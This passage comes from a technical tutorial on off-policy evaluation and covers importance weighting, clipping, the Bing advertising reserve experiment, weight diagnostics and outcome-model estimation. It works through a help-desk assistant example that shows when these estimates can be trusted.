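Because the weights average 1 in expectation, this estimate is unbiased for any b chosen in advance. Jeunen and Gupta prove that self-normalisation behaves in large samples like a baseline equal to V, which is usually not the best choice. The variance is lowest when b is the covariance of w and w y divided by the variance of w. For the help desk, that is 1.85/4.56 = 0.41, close to the success rate of answered hard requests, whose large weights cause most of the noise. Using this baseline lowers the standard error to 0.036, and in the sample with 60 answered hard requests the estimate is 0.649.

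The evaluator has to estimate the best baseline. Estimating it from the same records reintroduces a bias of order 1/n, but estimating it on one part of the log and applying it to another avoids this. Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalisation a convenient default for very small samples. The choice between the two methods hardly matters when the two policies are similar.

Bottou and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that self-normalisation gives wrong answers when the logging policy has left some cases unexplored. For the assistant that never answered a hard request, the plain estimate was 0.45, and the average weight of 0.5 was a warning sign. Self-normalisation divides the estimate by the average weight, which gives 0.9, the success rate on routine requests alone. An evaluator who uses it should therefore check the average weight first.

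### Capping or discarding large weights

A more drastic way to reduce the noise is to limit the weights. Capping replaces every weight above a limit c with c, while discarding sets those weights to zero. Authors use "clipping" for both. When outcomes can't be negative, both methods bias the estimate downwards, because they leave out part of what the target policy would have achieved.

Whether capping the weights is worthwhile depends on the amount of data. In the help desk example, a cap of 5 reduces the contribution of the 20 successful answers to hard requests from 200 to 100, which lowers the expected estimate from 0.65 to 0.55. With 100 records, capping still lowers the mean squared error, from 0.021 to 0.017, because the variance falls by more than the squared bias rises. With 1,000 records, the capped estimate has a mean squared error of 0.011, five times that of the uncapped estimate.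 *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) chooses the cap that minimises the mean squared error estimated from the data.

A cap is useful only if some weights exceed it. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested this by varying the lowest probability that the logging policy could give an action. With a minimum of 2%, no weight could exceed 50, so a cap of 50 had no effect. With a minimum of 0.5%, the same cap reduced the median error from 0.111 to 0.090. The exact cap may not matter much, although a cap of 1 would remove all upward weighting. In simulated advertising data, *Beyond IPS* found that caps of 10, 20 and 100 gave errors within 0.52 percentage points of one another at every level of overlap.

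Bottou and colleagues discard large weights and then bound the bias. If outcomes lie between 0 and M, and the remaining weights average W, then the target policy spends a share 1 − W of its time on cases that the estimate ignores. Those cases can add anything from 0 to M(1 − W):

clipped value ≤ V(psi) ≤ clipped value + M(1 − W)

In the help desk example, discarding answers with weights above 5 removes every answer to a hard request. The clipped value is 0.45 and the remaining weights average 0.5, so the true value lies between 0.45 and 0.95, ignoring sampling error. The range would be the same for an assistant that had never answered a hard request. Clipping discards useful data here, since the plain estimate gave a narrower interval of 0.56 to 0.74 from the same log.

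Bottou and colleagues call the range between these two bounds the inner confidence interval, and the sampling error around the clipped value the outer one. The final interval combines both. For the help desk, the outer interval is about 0.45 ± 0.03. More data of the same kind would narrow a wide outer interval, but narrowing a wide inner interval requires the logging policy to try the neglected actions more often.

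Bottou and colleagues got consistent results by setting the limit to the fifth-largest weight in the data and discarding every weight at or above it. They admit that the theory requires choosing the limit before seeing the data. The rule also suits continuous weights better than tied ones. In the help desk data, 50 records share the largest weight, so the rule would discard all 50.

In some systems, no cap on the weights makes both the variance and the bound on the bias low enough. In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) studied product recommendations at the advertising company Criteo, where each action is a whole ranked list of products and there are enormously many possible lists. They wanted to detect improvements of about 1%. For one change that Criteo had tested live, the variance was low enough only with a cap below 10², while the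 bound on the bias was low enough only with a cap above 10²³. They also point out that the bias is small only if the new policy gets poor results from the actions it favours much more than the old policy did, whereas a company proposing a new policy hopes those actions will do well.

A common compromise is to cap the weights and then self-normalise. Gilotte and colleagues explain that this fills in the part removed by capping by assuming that the cases with large weights turn out about as well as the rest. That assumption is badly wrong on the help desk, where the correct value is 0.65. Discarding weights above 5 and then normalising gives 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, and capping at 5 and then normalising gives 0.55/0.75 = 0.73. Gilotte and colleagues therefore model the removed part separately for different contexts. On the help desk, capping the weights at 5 and normalising within each type of request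 gives 0.9 for routine requests and 0.4 for hard ones, which average to 0.65.

### The Bing experiment

Bottou and colleagues tested reweighting on Bing's live advertising system. A search page can show advertisements in the prominent "mainline" or a less noticeable sidebar. To appear in the mainline, an advertisement needs a score above a threshold called the reserve. The researchers wanted to know how the number of mainline advertisements, clicks and revenue per page would have changed if Bing had raised or lowered all its mainline reserves by some percentage.

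The researchers multiplied the reserves on each page by a random number to create overlap. The multipliers followed a log-normal distribution (one whose logarithm follows a bell curve) with a mean of 1 and a spread parameter of 0.3, which put 95% of them between 0.52 and 1.74. The system assigned page views to the experiment regardless of the user, because the researchers were not studying how users react over time. They collected records of 22 million result pages over five consecutive weeks.

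The action is a continuous number, so the weight is a ratio of probability densities. To estimate the effect of cutting reserves by 30%, for example, the evaluator divides the density of the page's multiplier under a distribution with mean 0.7 by its density under the original distribution. A page with a multiplier of 0.6 gets a weight of about 3.1, and one with a multiplier of 1.2 gets a weight of about 0.2.

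Bottou and colleagues plotted 95% intervals for changes from about −50% to +100%. The inner intervals widened sharply once the proposed change went beyond the range the random multipliers had covered. Revenue had wider intervals than the other measures because a few very competitive searches command high prices.

To check the estimates directly, the researchers ran a second, equally large group of pages over the same weeks, with reserves about 18% lower. The measured results closely matched the estimates from the first group. This is good evidence that the method works for changes well inside the explored range, but it does not test the estimates at the edges.

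A third group of pages, without any randomisation, was a baseline for measuring the experiment's side effects. The random multipliers caused a small but statistically significant increase in the number of mainline advertisements, and no significant difference in clicks or revenue.

The researchers could also use the same 22 million records to answer questions they had not planned for. They could estimate the effect of setting different reserves for different searches, such as "car insurance" and a philosophical term with little advertising potential, and how much randomisation would be acceptable in a future experiment.

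A single fixed reserve is harder to evaluate because almost no logged page used exactly that value. Bottou and colleagues suggest estimating the outcome for reserves spread narrowly around that value, first with a small variance and then with twice that variance. If the outcome changes smoothly with the reserve, the second spread causes about twice the error of the first, so doubling the first estimate and subtracting the second removes most of the error.

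### Weights on what the user saw

Bing users see the advertisements but not the reserve, and many reserves would have put the same advertisements on the page. Bottou and colleagues used this to get more precise estimates from the same data. For each page, they worked out the range of multipliers that would have produced the advertisements it showed. The new weight is the probability of that range under the target distribution divided by its probability under the logging distribution.

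Suppose a page would have shown the same advertisements with any multiplier from 0.5 to 1.5. A multiplier falls in this range about 92% of the time under the original distribution and about 83% of the time with reserves cut by 30%. The weight is therefore 0.90 for any multiplier in the range, whereas the earlier method would have given 3.1 for a multiplier of 0.6 and 0.2 for a multiplier of 1.2. If a page has no eligible advertisements, every reserve leads to the same result, so the weight is 1.

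With these weights, the inner intervals for clicks and mainline advertisements were clearly narrower, and the researchers could evaluate larger changes in the reserves without collecting new data.

The action must affect the outcome only through the new variable. The displayed advertisements meet this condition for clicks but not for revenue, because the scores also influence the price an advertiser pays for a click. For revenue, Bottou and colleagues weighted on both the advertisements and the prices of the ones users clicked, which again improved the estimates considerably. The evaluator must also know how the action leads to the new variable. Bing's engineers could calculate which advertisements would appear under any reserve because they had built the system.

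An evaluator of recommendations might weight on the category of a product instead of the product itself (the action), which is valid if only the category affects the outcome. Taufiq, Cornish and colleagues (2023), in *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, go further and weight on the outcome, using the ratio of its probability under the target policy to its probability under the logging policy. They prove that if all the weights are known exactly, weighting on the outcome gives the lowest variance, followed by weighting on the category and then on the action. When the action has no effect on the outcome, every outcome weight is 1 and the estimate is the ordinary average, whereas action weights would only add noise.

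However, the evaluator rarely knows the outcome weights. On the help desk, the weight for a success is 0.65/0.78 = 0.83, and calculating it requires the 0.65 that the evaluator is trying to find. Taufiq and colleagues estimate the weights instead, using the fact that the weight for an outcome equals the average ordinary weight among records with that outcome. When the outcome is only success or failure, estimating the weights from the same log gains nothing, because the average weight among successes times the share of successes is exactly the plain reweighted estimate. With more varied outcomes, a regression of the ordinary weights on the outcome can smooth out some of their noise, but errors in that regression carry over into the estimate.

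## Why the weights' variance explodes, and how to measure it

A reweighted estimate is right on average, but any single estimate can be far from the truth by chance. The likely error grows much faster than the difference between the two policies, because the variance depends on the squares of the weights.

### From the variance to the squared weights

The variance calculated earlier for the help desk has the general form

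Var(estimate) = (E_p[w²y²] − V²) / n

The target policy's value, V, does not depend on the logging policy, so only E_p[w²y²] can grow as the two policies become less similar. If every outcome lies between −M and M, this term is at most M² times the mean squared weight, E_p[w²]. The term can stay small as E_p[w²] grows, but only if outcomes are close to zero wherever the weights are large.

The weights average 1, so their mean square equals 1 plus their variance. Written out, this is

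E_p[w²] = 1 + Σ_z p(z) Σ_x (psi(x|z) − p(x|z))² / p(x|z)

Statisticians call the double sum the chi-squared divergence between the policies. It is zero when the policies are identical. The formula divides each squared difference by the logging probability, so the same difference counts fifty times as much for an action the logging policy takes 1% of the time as for one it takes 50% of the time.

The help desk's original logs have a mean squared weight of 0.5/0.9 + 0.5/0.1 = 5.56 for the policy of always answering. If the assistant had answered only 1% of hard requests instead of 10%, and had treated routine ones as before, a log of 1,000 requests would contain about 5 answered hard requests instead of 50, each with a weight of 100 instead of 10. There would be a tenth as many of these records, but their squared weights would be a hundred times larger, so the mean squared weight would rise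 to 0.5/0.9 + 0.5/0.01 = 50.6.

The standard error rises from 0.046 to 0.142. One more success among the five answered hard requests would raise the estimate by 0.10. The 95% interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.93, which is too wide to show whether always answering would do worse than this logging policy, whose value is 0.79. The evaluator would need about 9,700 records to bring the standard error back to 0.046.

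### Two bell curves

The growth is easiest to see when the action is a single number, such as a price adjustment. Suppose the logging policy draws it from N(0,1), a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target policy draws it from N(d,1), the same curve shifted by d. The weight is the ratio of the two densities:

w(x) = exp(dx − d²/2)

For a draw from N(0,1), the average of exp(tx) is exp(t²/2). The mean squared weight is therefore

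E_p[w²] = exp(−d²) × E_p[exp(2dx)] = exp(−d²) × exp(2d²) = exp(d²)

The effective sample size is the number of records divided by the mean of the squared weights. It is roughly the number of records from the target policy that would be as informative as the weighted data.

| Shift d | Mean squared weight | Effective share of the log | Effective size of 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 37% | 3,679 |
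| 2 | 54.6 | 1.8% | 183 |
| 3 | 8,103 | 0.012% | 1.2 |

The log becomes 20 times less informative when the target moves from 1 to 2, and another 148 times less informative when the target moves from 2 to 3.

Small differences also add up. If an action has nine independent parts and the target policy shifts each of them by 1, the mean squared weight is exp(9), the same as for a single shift of 3. Weights multiplied over many successive decisions grow in the same way. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, points out that having more parts does harm only when it moves the distributions further apart. It tends to do so, but in many applications it does not.

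A change in spread matters too. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, give a formula for bell curves with any means and spreads. For a logging policy N(0,1) and a target policy with mean d and variance v, it becomes

E_p[w²] = exp(d²/(2 − v)) / √(v(2 − v))

The mean squared weight is infinite if v is 2 or more, because the target policy then takes extreme actions far more often than the logging policy does. A very narrow target also makes it large. If the target has the same mean as the logging policy and a tenth of its standard deviation, the mean squared weight is 7.1, and it grows without limit as the target narrows to a single value. Bing's engineers had this problem when they wanted to evaluate one fixed reserve.

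### How many records are enough

The variance formula can greatly exaggerate the amount of data that reweighting needs. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, measure the distance between the distributions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the weight under the target policy:

L = E_psi[log w]

They prove that about exp(L) records are both necessary and sufficient, provided that log w stays close to its average when the target policy chooses the actions. Their theorem has two parts. If the outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the log contains exp(L + t) records, then

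average absolute error ≤ exp(−t/4) + 2√P_psi(log w > L + t/2)

If it contains only exp(L − t) records, then for any δ between 0 and 1

P(mean weight ≥ 1 − δ) ≤ exp(−t/2) + P_psi(log w ≤ L − t/2) / (1 − δ)

The second part concerns an outcome that always equals 1, so its reweighted estimate is the mean weight. When the log is too small, that mean is usually well below 1. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a similar result for the self-normalised estimate.

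For the shifted bell curve, L = d²/2. At d = 3 the theorem's figure is exp(4.5), or about 90 records, while the mean squared weight is about 8,100. The theorem's figure reflects the actions the target policy mostly chooses, which are around 3, where the weight is about 90. The mean squared weight, and with it the variance, is so large because of actions that have enormous weights but are almost never taken. Half of the mean squared weight comes from actions above 6, where the weights exceed 700,000. The logging policy takes such an action about once in a billion records, and even the target policy does so only about once in 740. Ignoring all actions above 5 would change the estimated success rate by at most 0.023 on average but would reduce the mean squared weight from 8,103 to about 1,290.

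Even so, 90 records would not be enough at d = 3. The largest action in a log of that size is typically about 2.4, and the target policy would choose a larger one 72% of the time. Here log w has a standard deviation of 3 around its average of 4.5, so the theorem only places the requirement somewhere around exp(1.5) to exp(7.5), or 4 to 1,800 records. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find tight error bounds. The theorem is even less useful for the help desk with the 1% logging policy, where exp(L) is 10.5 but an answered hard request appears only once in 200 records. Half of the target policy's actions there have a log weight of 0.1 and half have 4.6, so none is near the average.

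The theorem is more informative when a record combines many small independent choices, because the average of log w then grows faster than its standard deviation. One of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples amounts to counting heads in 100 coin tosses, where the logging coin is fair and the target coin lands heads 70% of the time. The number of records needed is about 3,700 based on the KL divergence and about 2.8 million based on the mean squared weight. In *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions*, Brown (2026) finds the same threshold for a related method, which accepts or rejects draws instead of weighting them. The error falls from its maximum to zero over a range that, on a logarithmic scale, is set by the standard deviation of log w.

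The gap between the two measures is not always large. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) find that in simulations of rare events, as the event becomes rarer, the two measures give sample sizes that grow at the same rate and differ only by a constant. Sanz-Alonso and Wang also show that the mean squared weight sets the necessary sample size when the target policy's weights, and not just their logarithms, stay close to their average. For bounded outcomes, they guarantee that a logged dataset much larger than the mean squared weight is enough. An evaluator planning data collection can therefore treat exp(L) as a rough minimum and the mean squared weight as the safer figure.

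### When a bad estimate looks precise

The true variance depends on unknown outcome rates, so evaluators usually estimate it from the same log they use to estimate the policy's value. This fails when the log lacks the records that cause most of the variance.

With the 1% logging policy, about 14% of logs of 1,000 requests contain no successful answer to a hard request. The plain estimate is then about 0.45, and the standard error calculated from the log is 0.017. This gives an interval of 0.42 to 0.48, although the true value is 0.65 and the true standard error is 0.142. The calculation squares w y, so a failed answer contributes nothing, however large its weight. The standard error of the self-normalised estimate uses each outcome's distance from the mean, so failures do count. If the log contains five failed answers to hard requests, this standard error is about 0.10. But if the log contains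 no answered hard requests, the self-normalised estimate is 0.9 with a standard error of 0.014, which is even more misleading.

In Chatterjee and Diaconis's coin example, the estimated standard deviation also stayed fairly small over samples of up to a million draws, even while the actual error was large. They prove that, for any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably be below it, however far apart the two distributions are. The bound on that sample size is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so this is an objection of principle and not a practical rule. A small estimated variance is necessary for a good estimate but does not guarantee one. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes the same problem in rare-event simulation, where many draws with moderate weights can make the sample variance look reliable. Brown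 proves that inaccurate simulations can likewise pass popular diagnostics for the accept-or-reject method.

Even a very large simulation can miss the heavy weights. Sanz-Alonso used 100 million draws to estimate the chi-squared divergence for shifted bell curves, and reported necessary sample sizes of about 1,000 for a shift of 3 and 10,000 for a shift of 3.5. Putting the exact divergence into the same bound gives about 6,700 and 173,000. The likely reason for the gap is that the draws came from the unshifted curve and rarely reached the actions with the largest weights.

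An evaluator can often avoid this problem because both policies are known rules. For each logged context, the evaluator can add up psi(x|z)²/p(x|z) over all possible actions, including those the logging policy did not take, then average the sums. The sum is 1.11 for a routine request and 100 for a hard one, so the average is close to 50.6 even if the log contains no answered hard requests. When there are too many actions to list, the evaluator can draw actions from the target policy and average their weights, because E_p[w²] equals E_psi[w]. Neither calculation helps if the logging probabilities are wrong or the log lacks an important kind of context.

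### The mean weight

Four diagnostics use the weights in the log. The table gives three of them for the policy of always answering, whose true value is 0.65, on different help-desk logs. Except where stated, each log contains the expected number of every kind of record.

| Log | Mean weight | Largest weight's share | Effective sample size | Plain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 requests, 10% of hard ones answered | 1.0 | 1% | 180 | 0.65 |
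| 1,000 requests, 1% of hard ones answered | 1.0 | 10% | 20 | 0.65 |
| 100 requests, 1% logging policy, no hard ones answered by chance | 0.5 | 2.2% | 45 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 requests, 10% logging policy, difficulty label missing and probabilities estimated | 1.0 | 0.2% | 500 | 0.85 |

The log without the difficulty label has the best diagnostics but the most biased estimate. We can use the weights to detect policies that are too far apart, but not to detect incomplete context.

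The first check is still to compare the mean weight with 1. A low mean can result from missing overlap, from wrong logging probabilities or, as in the log of 100 requests, from rare records that happen to be absent. This is common: 61% of logs of that size from the 1% logging policy contain no answered hard request. The same happens with the bell curves at d = 3, where about half of all logs of 1,000 records contain no action above 3.2, and the mean weight in those logs averages only 0.58.

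The mean weight can differ from 1 by chance, and the likely size of the difference depends on the variance of the weights. For 1,000 requests, the standard error of the mean is 0.07 with the original logging policy and 0.22 with the 1% policy, so a mean of 0.8 would be a clear warning in the first case and unremarkable in the second. The estimate can be imprecise even when the mean is close to 1, as in the log with five answered hard requests.

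### The largest weight's share

The next check is to divide the largest weight by the sum of all weights. If one record's weight is a large part of the total, the estimate depends heavily on that record's outcome. Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend this ratio because it is not itself a weighted estimate. They suggest averaging it over many simulated samples and requiring the average to be below a limit such as 0.01. In their coin example, the ratio was stable and correctly showed that small samples were inadequate. An evaluator with a single log can compute the ratio only once, and a single value is less reliable than an average.

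Chatterjee and Diaconis also give an example in which the largest weight's share of the total fails as a warning sign. Suppose the logging policy chooses uniformly among 10,000 actions, while the target policy takes one particular action about half the time and spreads the rest evenly. A log of 1,000 records has a 90% chance of not containing the favoured action. In that case every weight is about 0.5 and the largest weight's share is only 0.1%, even though half of what the target policy would do is missing from the log. The problem is visible in the mean weight, which is about 0.5 when it should be close to 1.

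When several records share the same large weight, the ratio can also make the estimate seem to depend on more records than it does. In the original help-desk log, no record has more than 1% of the total weight, but the 50 answered hard requests together have half of it.

### Effective sample size

The usual formula for the effective sample size uses all the weights:

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The ESS formula comes from assuming that the outcomes are independent, have the same variance σ² and are unrelated to the weights. Their weighted average then has variance σ² Σ w_i² / (Σ w_i)², the same as an ordinary average of ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i² outcomes. In a large log, ESS approaches n/E_p[w²]. For the help desk, this gives 1,000/5.56 = 180 with the original logging policy and 1,000/50.6, or about 20, with the 1% policy.

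The effective sample size can fall much lower in medical data. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of treatment rules for stroke patients, reports an effective sample size of 93.6 from 44,894 patients, with a largest weight of 9.8 × 10¹⁴. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) reports 1.9 from 500 patients for one of its policies, with one patient carrying two thirds of the total weight. Both studies multiplied weights over a series of treatment decisions. Lee et al. note that their figure describes the weighted estimates, not the amount of data available for fitting a model.

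The stroke study cites a rule of thumb that the effective sample size should be at least 10% of the log. But the estimate's precision depends on the absolute effective sample size, and the percentage only measures how different the policies are. With a million requests, the 1% logging policy would still have an effective sample size of only 2% of the log, but that would be about 20,000 requests, with a standard error of 0.0045.

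Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, argue that the formula is a poor approximation of the true effective sample size, which compares the variance of the weighted estimate with that of an average over direct draws from the target. The usual derivation of the formula ignores the bias of self-normalisation, relies on two approximations and drops a term that links the weights to the outcomes. On the help desk, the self-normalised estimate is about as precise as a live trial on 142 requests, and the plain estimate is about as precise as one on 110, but the formula gives 180 for both.

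The formula also always gives a number between 1 and n, so Elvira and colleagues object that it can't detect an estimate with infinite variance, whose true effective sample size is 0. When they estimated the mean of a bell curve from draws of a shifted one, the formula always overstated the true size, and by more as the shift grew. The formula can also understate it. When the draws came from a curve somewhat wider than the target, the true size exceeded n for some spreads, because the extra extreme values helped to estimate the mean. A low value is therefore a strong warning but not proof of failure.

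A high effective sample size can mislead in simpler ways. If a log lacks the records with large weights, the remaining weights look even, which is why the log of 100 requests appears to have an effective sample size of 45 when the exact mean squared weight implies 2. Resampling a log in proportion to its weights, as in Little and Badawy's method, gives every new record the same weight, so the formula gives n even if all the new records are copies of one old record. The formula also ignores outcomes. For 1,000 records from identical policies it gives 1,000, even if the outcome being studied is a complaint that occurs once in 10,000 requests and probably isn't in the log.

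One response is to include the outcome by replacing w in the formula with w|y|. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes this version and credits it to Owen, and Elvira and colleagues propose the same change. For the original help-desk log, it gives 169 when the outcome is success and 40 when it is failure. The figures differ because this version measures error relative to the size of the average, and failures are less common under the target policy. Sanz-Alonso suggests a version that uses the KL divergence of the weights for cases where their variance may be infinite, and it gives 300 for the same log. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021) lists another, 1 divided by the largest weight's share, which gives 100. All of these figures come from one set of weights, so an evaluator should state which formula they used and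 not treat the result as an exact count.

### The shape of the tail

The last diagnostic uses the largest weights to judge whether even larger ones are likely to be missing. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) includes it in a method for stabilising weighted estimates. The method takes the M largest weights, where M is the smaller of 0.2n and 3√n (94 weights in a log of 1,000), and fits them with a generalized Pareto distribution, a family of curves for the upper tails of distributions. The fitted shape parameter, k̂ ("k-hat"), measures how slowly the tail thins out. If the true k is 0.5 or more, the weights have infinite variance, and if it is 1 or more, their mean is infinite too.

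To smooth the weights, the method replaces the M largest with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted curve, none of them above the largest original weight. Vehtari and colleagues find the smoothed estimates reliable when k̂ is below

min(1 − 1/log₁₀(n), 0.7)

The limit on k̂ is 0.5 for 100 records, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.7 for more than about 2,000. The limit can exceed 0.5 because smoothing keeps the variance finite while adding some bias. For unsmoothed weights, any k̂ above 0.5 is a reason for caution.

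The test is useful even when the weights' variance is finite. If the logging policy gives every action some minimum probability, the weights have an upper limit and therefore a finite variance, but Vehtari and colleagues explain that this limit can be so high that the estimate behaves as if the variance were infinite. In the example of the shifted bell curves, the weights have no upper limit, but their variance is finite for every d. At d = 3, k̂ is still typically above 0.7 in a log of 1,000 records, which correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable for a log of that size.

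The test relies on a smooth tail, so it suits continuous actions or large sets of actions. It is of little use on the help desk, where the answered requests have only two distinct weights, and it fails in the example with 10,000 actions, where every weight in the log is usually the same. Outcomes can make the tail of w y heavier or lighter than that of w, so Vehtari and colleagues sometimes apply the test to w y as well. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025), which uses k̂ to check approximations in Bayesian regression, cautions that a large value does not necessarily make an approximation useless. In policy evaluation, a large k̂ is mainly a reason to distrust the reported standard error.

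*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a method for evaluating language-model systems, combines several of these checks. It reports the effective share of the sample, the largest weight's share and the 99.5th percentile of the weights. It also reports another estimate of the tail's shape, fitted to different numbers of the largest weights to see whether the result is stable. Such diagnostics determine whether an estimate is fit to report.

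## Fitting a conditional model of the outcome

Reweighting becomes unreliable when a few records must represent many cases that the logging policy rarely produced. A conditional model predicts the outcomes in those cases. The context must still block every back-door path, and the model must predict accurately for actions that may hardly appear in the logs.

### Fitting, predicting and averaging

The first step is to fit a function f(z,x) that estimates E[y|z,x], the average outcome for each context and action. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Triply Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe this as an ordinary regression problem. The evaluator chooses the f that minimises the squared errors on the logs:

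Σ (y_i − f(z_i,x_i))²

Next, the evaluator takes each logged context, predicts the outcome of every action the target policy might choose there, and averages the predictions using the target policy's probabilities. The mean of these averages over all n contexts is the estimate:

estimate = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_x psi(x|z_i) f(z_i,x)

If there are too many actions to list, the evaluator can sample some from psi and average the model's predictions for them. The evaluator uses the logged actions and outcomes only to fit the model.

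On the help desk, the simplest model is the table of four success rates, which gives the correct estimate of 0.65 for always answering. With 1,000 records, the standard error is 0.036, compared with 0.046 for plain reweighting. The model does better because it corrects for chance variation in the number of hard requests that the assistant answered. If the assistant had answered 60 hard requests instead of 50, with 24 successes, the fitted rate would still have been 0.4.

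Reweighting can make the same correction if the evaluator estimates the logging probabilities from the log. With 60 answers to 500 hard requests, the estimated probability is 0.12 and each answer has a weight of 8.33. The 24 successes contribute 24 × 8.33 / 1,000 = 0.20, the same as in the model's estimate. The two methods differ only when the model does more than estimate a separate rate for each combination of context and action.

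Some decisions depend on more than the mean outcome. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, points out that an evaluator concerned with risk may want the average of the worst outcomes, and that medians and other quantiles are less sensitive to outliers in small samples. To estimate these quantities, the evaluator fits the whole distribution p(y|z,x). They then draw an action from psi for each logged context, and an outcome from the fitted distribution for that context and action. These outcomes approximate the interventional distribution, so the evaluator can calculate any quantile from them.

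### One fit for many policies

The first step doesn't use the target policy, so an evaluator can use one fit for any number of policies. The four success rates give estimates of 0.65 for always answering, 0.75 for always escalating and 0.80 for answering only routine requests. The formula needs no importance weights because the evaluator averages over the target policy's actions directly instead of reweighting an average over the logged actions.

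However, comparing many policies with one fitted model is risky. *Offline Contextual Bandits for Wireless Network Optimization* (2021) warns that a program that always picks the action with the highest predicted reward may be picking the model's largest overestimates. Suppose ten actions all have a true success rate of 0.5, and the model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten predictions will average about 0.65. The evaluator should therefore assess the winning policy with a model fitted to records not used to choose it.

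### Where the difference between the policies reappears

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, calculate the variance of this method for a model fixed in advance. The variance depends only on how much the predictions vary between contexts, so the logging policy doesn't affect it. On the help desk, the standard error with 1,000 requests would be 0.008, whether the assistant had answered 10% of the hard requests or 1%.

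But the evaluator has to fit the model to the logs. In the original log, the success rate for answering hard requests comes from only 50 records. If the assistant had answered 1% of hard requests, that rate would come from about five records, and the standard error of the whole estimate would be about 0.11, only slightly better than the 0.142 for reweighting.

To do much better, a model has to use information about one kind of case to predict another. For example, a regression might assume that answering has the same effect on routine and hard requests, when it actually raises the success rate by 0.1 for routine requests and lowers it by 0.3 for hard ones. Fitted to the original log, the regression gives a common effect of −0.1. It predicts a success rate of 0.88 for answering routine requests and 0.58 for answering hard ones, so the estimate for always answering is 0.73 instead of 0.65.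 Because the model is misspecified, more data of the same kind would not correct this error.

Machine-learning researchers call this situation covariate shift, in which the distribution of a model's inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcome does not. Here the inputs are the context and the action. Liu and colleagues note that policy evaluation is a relatively simple case because the contexts keep the same distribution and only the actions shift. Still, the evaluator fits the model to one mix of actions and uses it to predict outcomes under another.

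Write Δ(z,x) for the model's error, f(z,x) − E[y|z,x]. As Dudík and colleagues show, the bias of the estimate is the average of this error under the target policy. Importance weights convert that into an average over the logs:

bias = E_psi[Δ] = E_p[wΔ]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. Therefore

|bias| ≤ √E_p[w²] × √E_p[Δ²]

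The bias is at most the root mean squared weight times the model's root mean squared error on the logs. The mean squared weight also determines the variance of reweighting, but there it is divided by n, so more data can compensate for it. In the bias bound, its square root multiplies the model's error, which more data will not remove if the model is misspecified.

The table applies the bound to the regression with a common effect of answering, fitted to very large logs from two logging policies.

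| Hard requests answered in the logs | Root mean squared weight | Model's error on the logs | Bound on the bias | Actual bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.36 | 0.060 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 7.11 | 0.027 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

When the logging policy answers fewer hard requests, the model fits the logs better but gives a worse estimate. Its errors are largest for answers to hard requests, which now make up only 0.5% of the log. The estimate in the second row is 0.83, higher than the logging policy's value of 0.79, so a manager would conclude that always answering is an improvement.

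An ordinary test of predictive accuracy would hardly show the problem. Even a perfect model would have a mean squared error of about 0.154 on the second log, because individual requests succeed or fail partly by chance. The misspecified model's error is only 0.0007 higher.

The bound is also hard to use in practice because the error in it is the distance from the true average outcome, which the evaluator doesn't know. *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) lists the difficulty of quantifying the bias as a major drawback of the method, because it is generally hard to say how closely a family of models can approximate the truth.

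Misspecification can cause a large bias even when the logs cover every action well. Dudík and colleagues took nine public classification data sets with 4 to 26 possible labels and simulated a logging policy that recorded only whether its chosen label was right. The policy chose labels uniformly at random, so no weight exceeded 26. They then used a linear model to estimate the error rate of a trained classifier. The linear model was clearly less accurate than reweighting on all nine data sets, mainly because of its bias. *From Weighting to Modeling* (Zhu, 2026) describes misspecified outcome models as common in practice.

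### A straight line through the bell curves

The example of the shifted bell curves shows how much a correct model can gain. The logging policy draws the action x from N(0,1) and the target policy draws it from N(d,1). Suppose the outcome follows a straight line plus random noise with variance σ²:

y = a + bx + noise

The target policy's average action is d, so its value is a + bd. The evaluator fits a line to the logs and reads off its height at d. In a large log, the estimates of a and b each have a variance of about σ²/n and are almost uncorrelated, so the variance of the result is

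Var(estimate) ≈ σ²(1 + d²) / n

For reweighting, the noise alone contributes a variance of σ² exp(d²)/n. At d = 3, σ²/n is multiplied by 10 for the line and by 8,103 for reweighting. The line needs less data because every record helps to determine its slope, including those far from the target policy's usual actions. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) find growth similar to the line's for linear regression with k inputs. When the mean of the inputs shifts by a distance d, the prediction error is of order (d² + k)/n, apart from a logarithmic factor.

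Now suppose the true relation is slightly curved:

y = a + bx + cx² + noise

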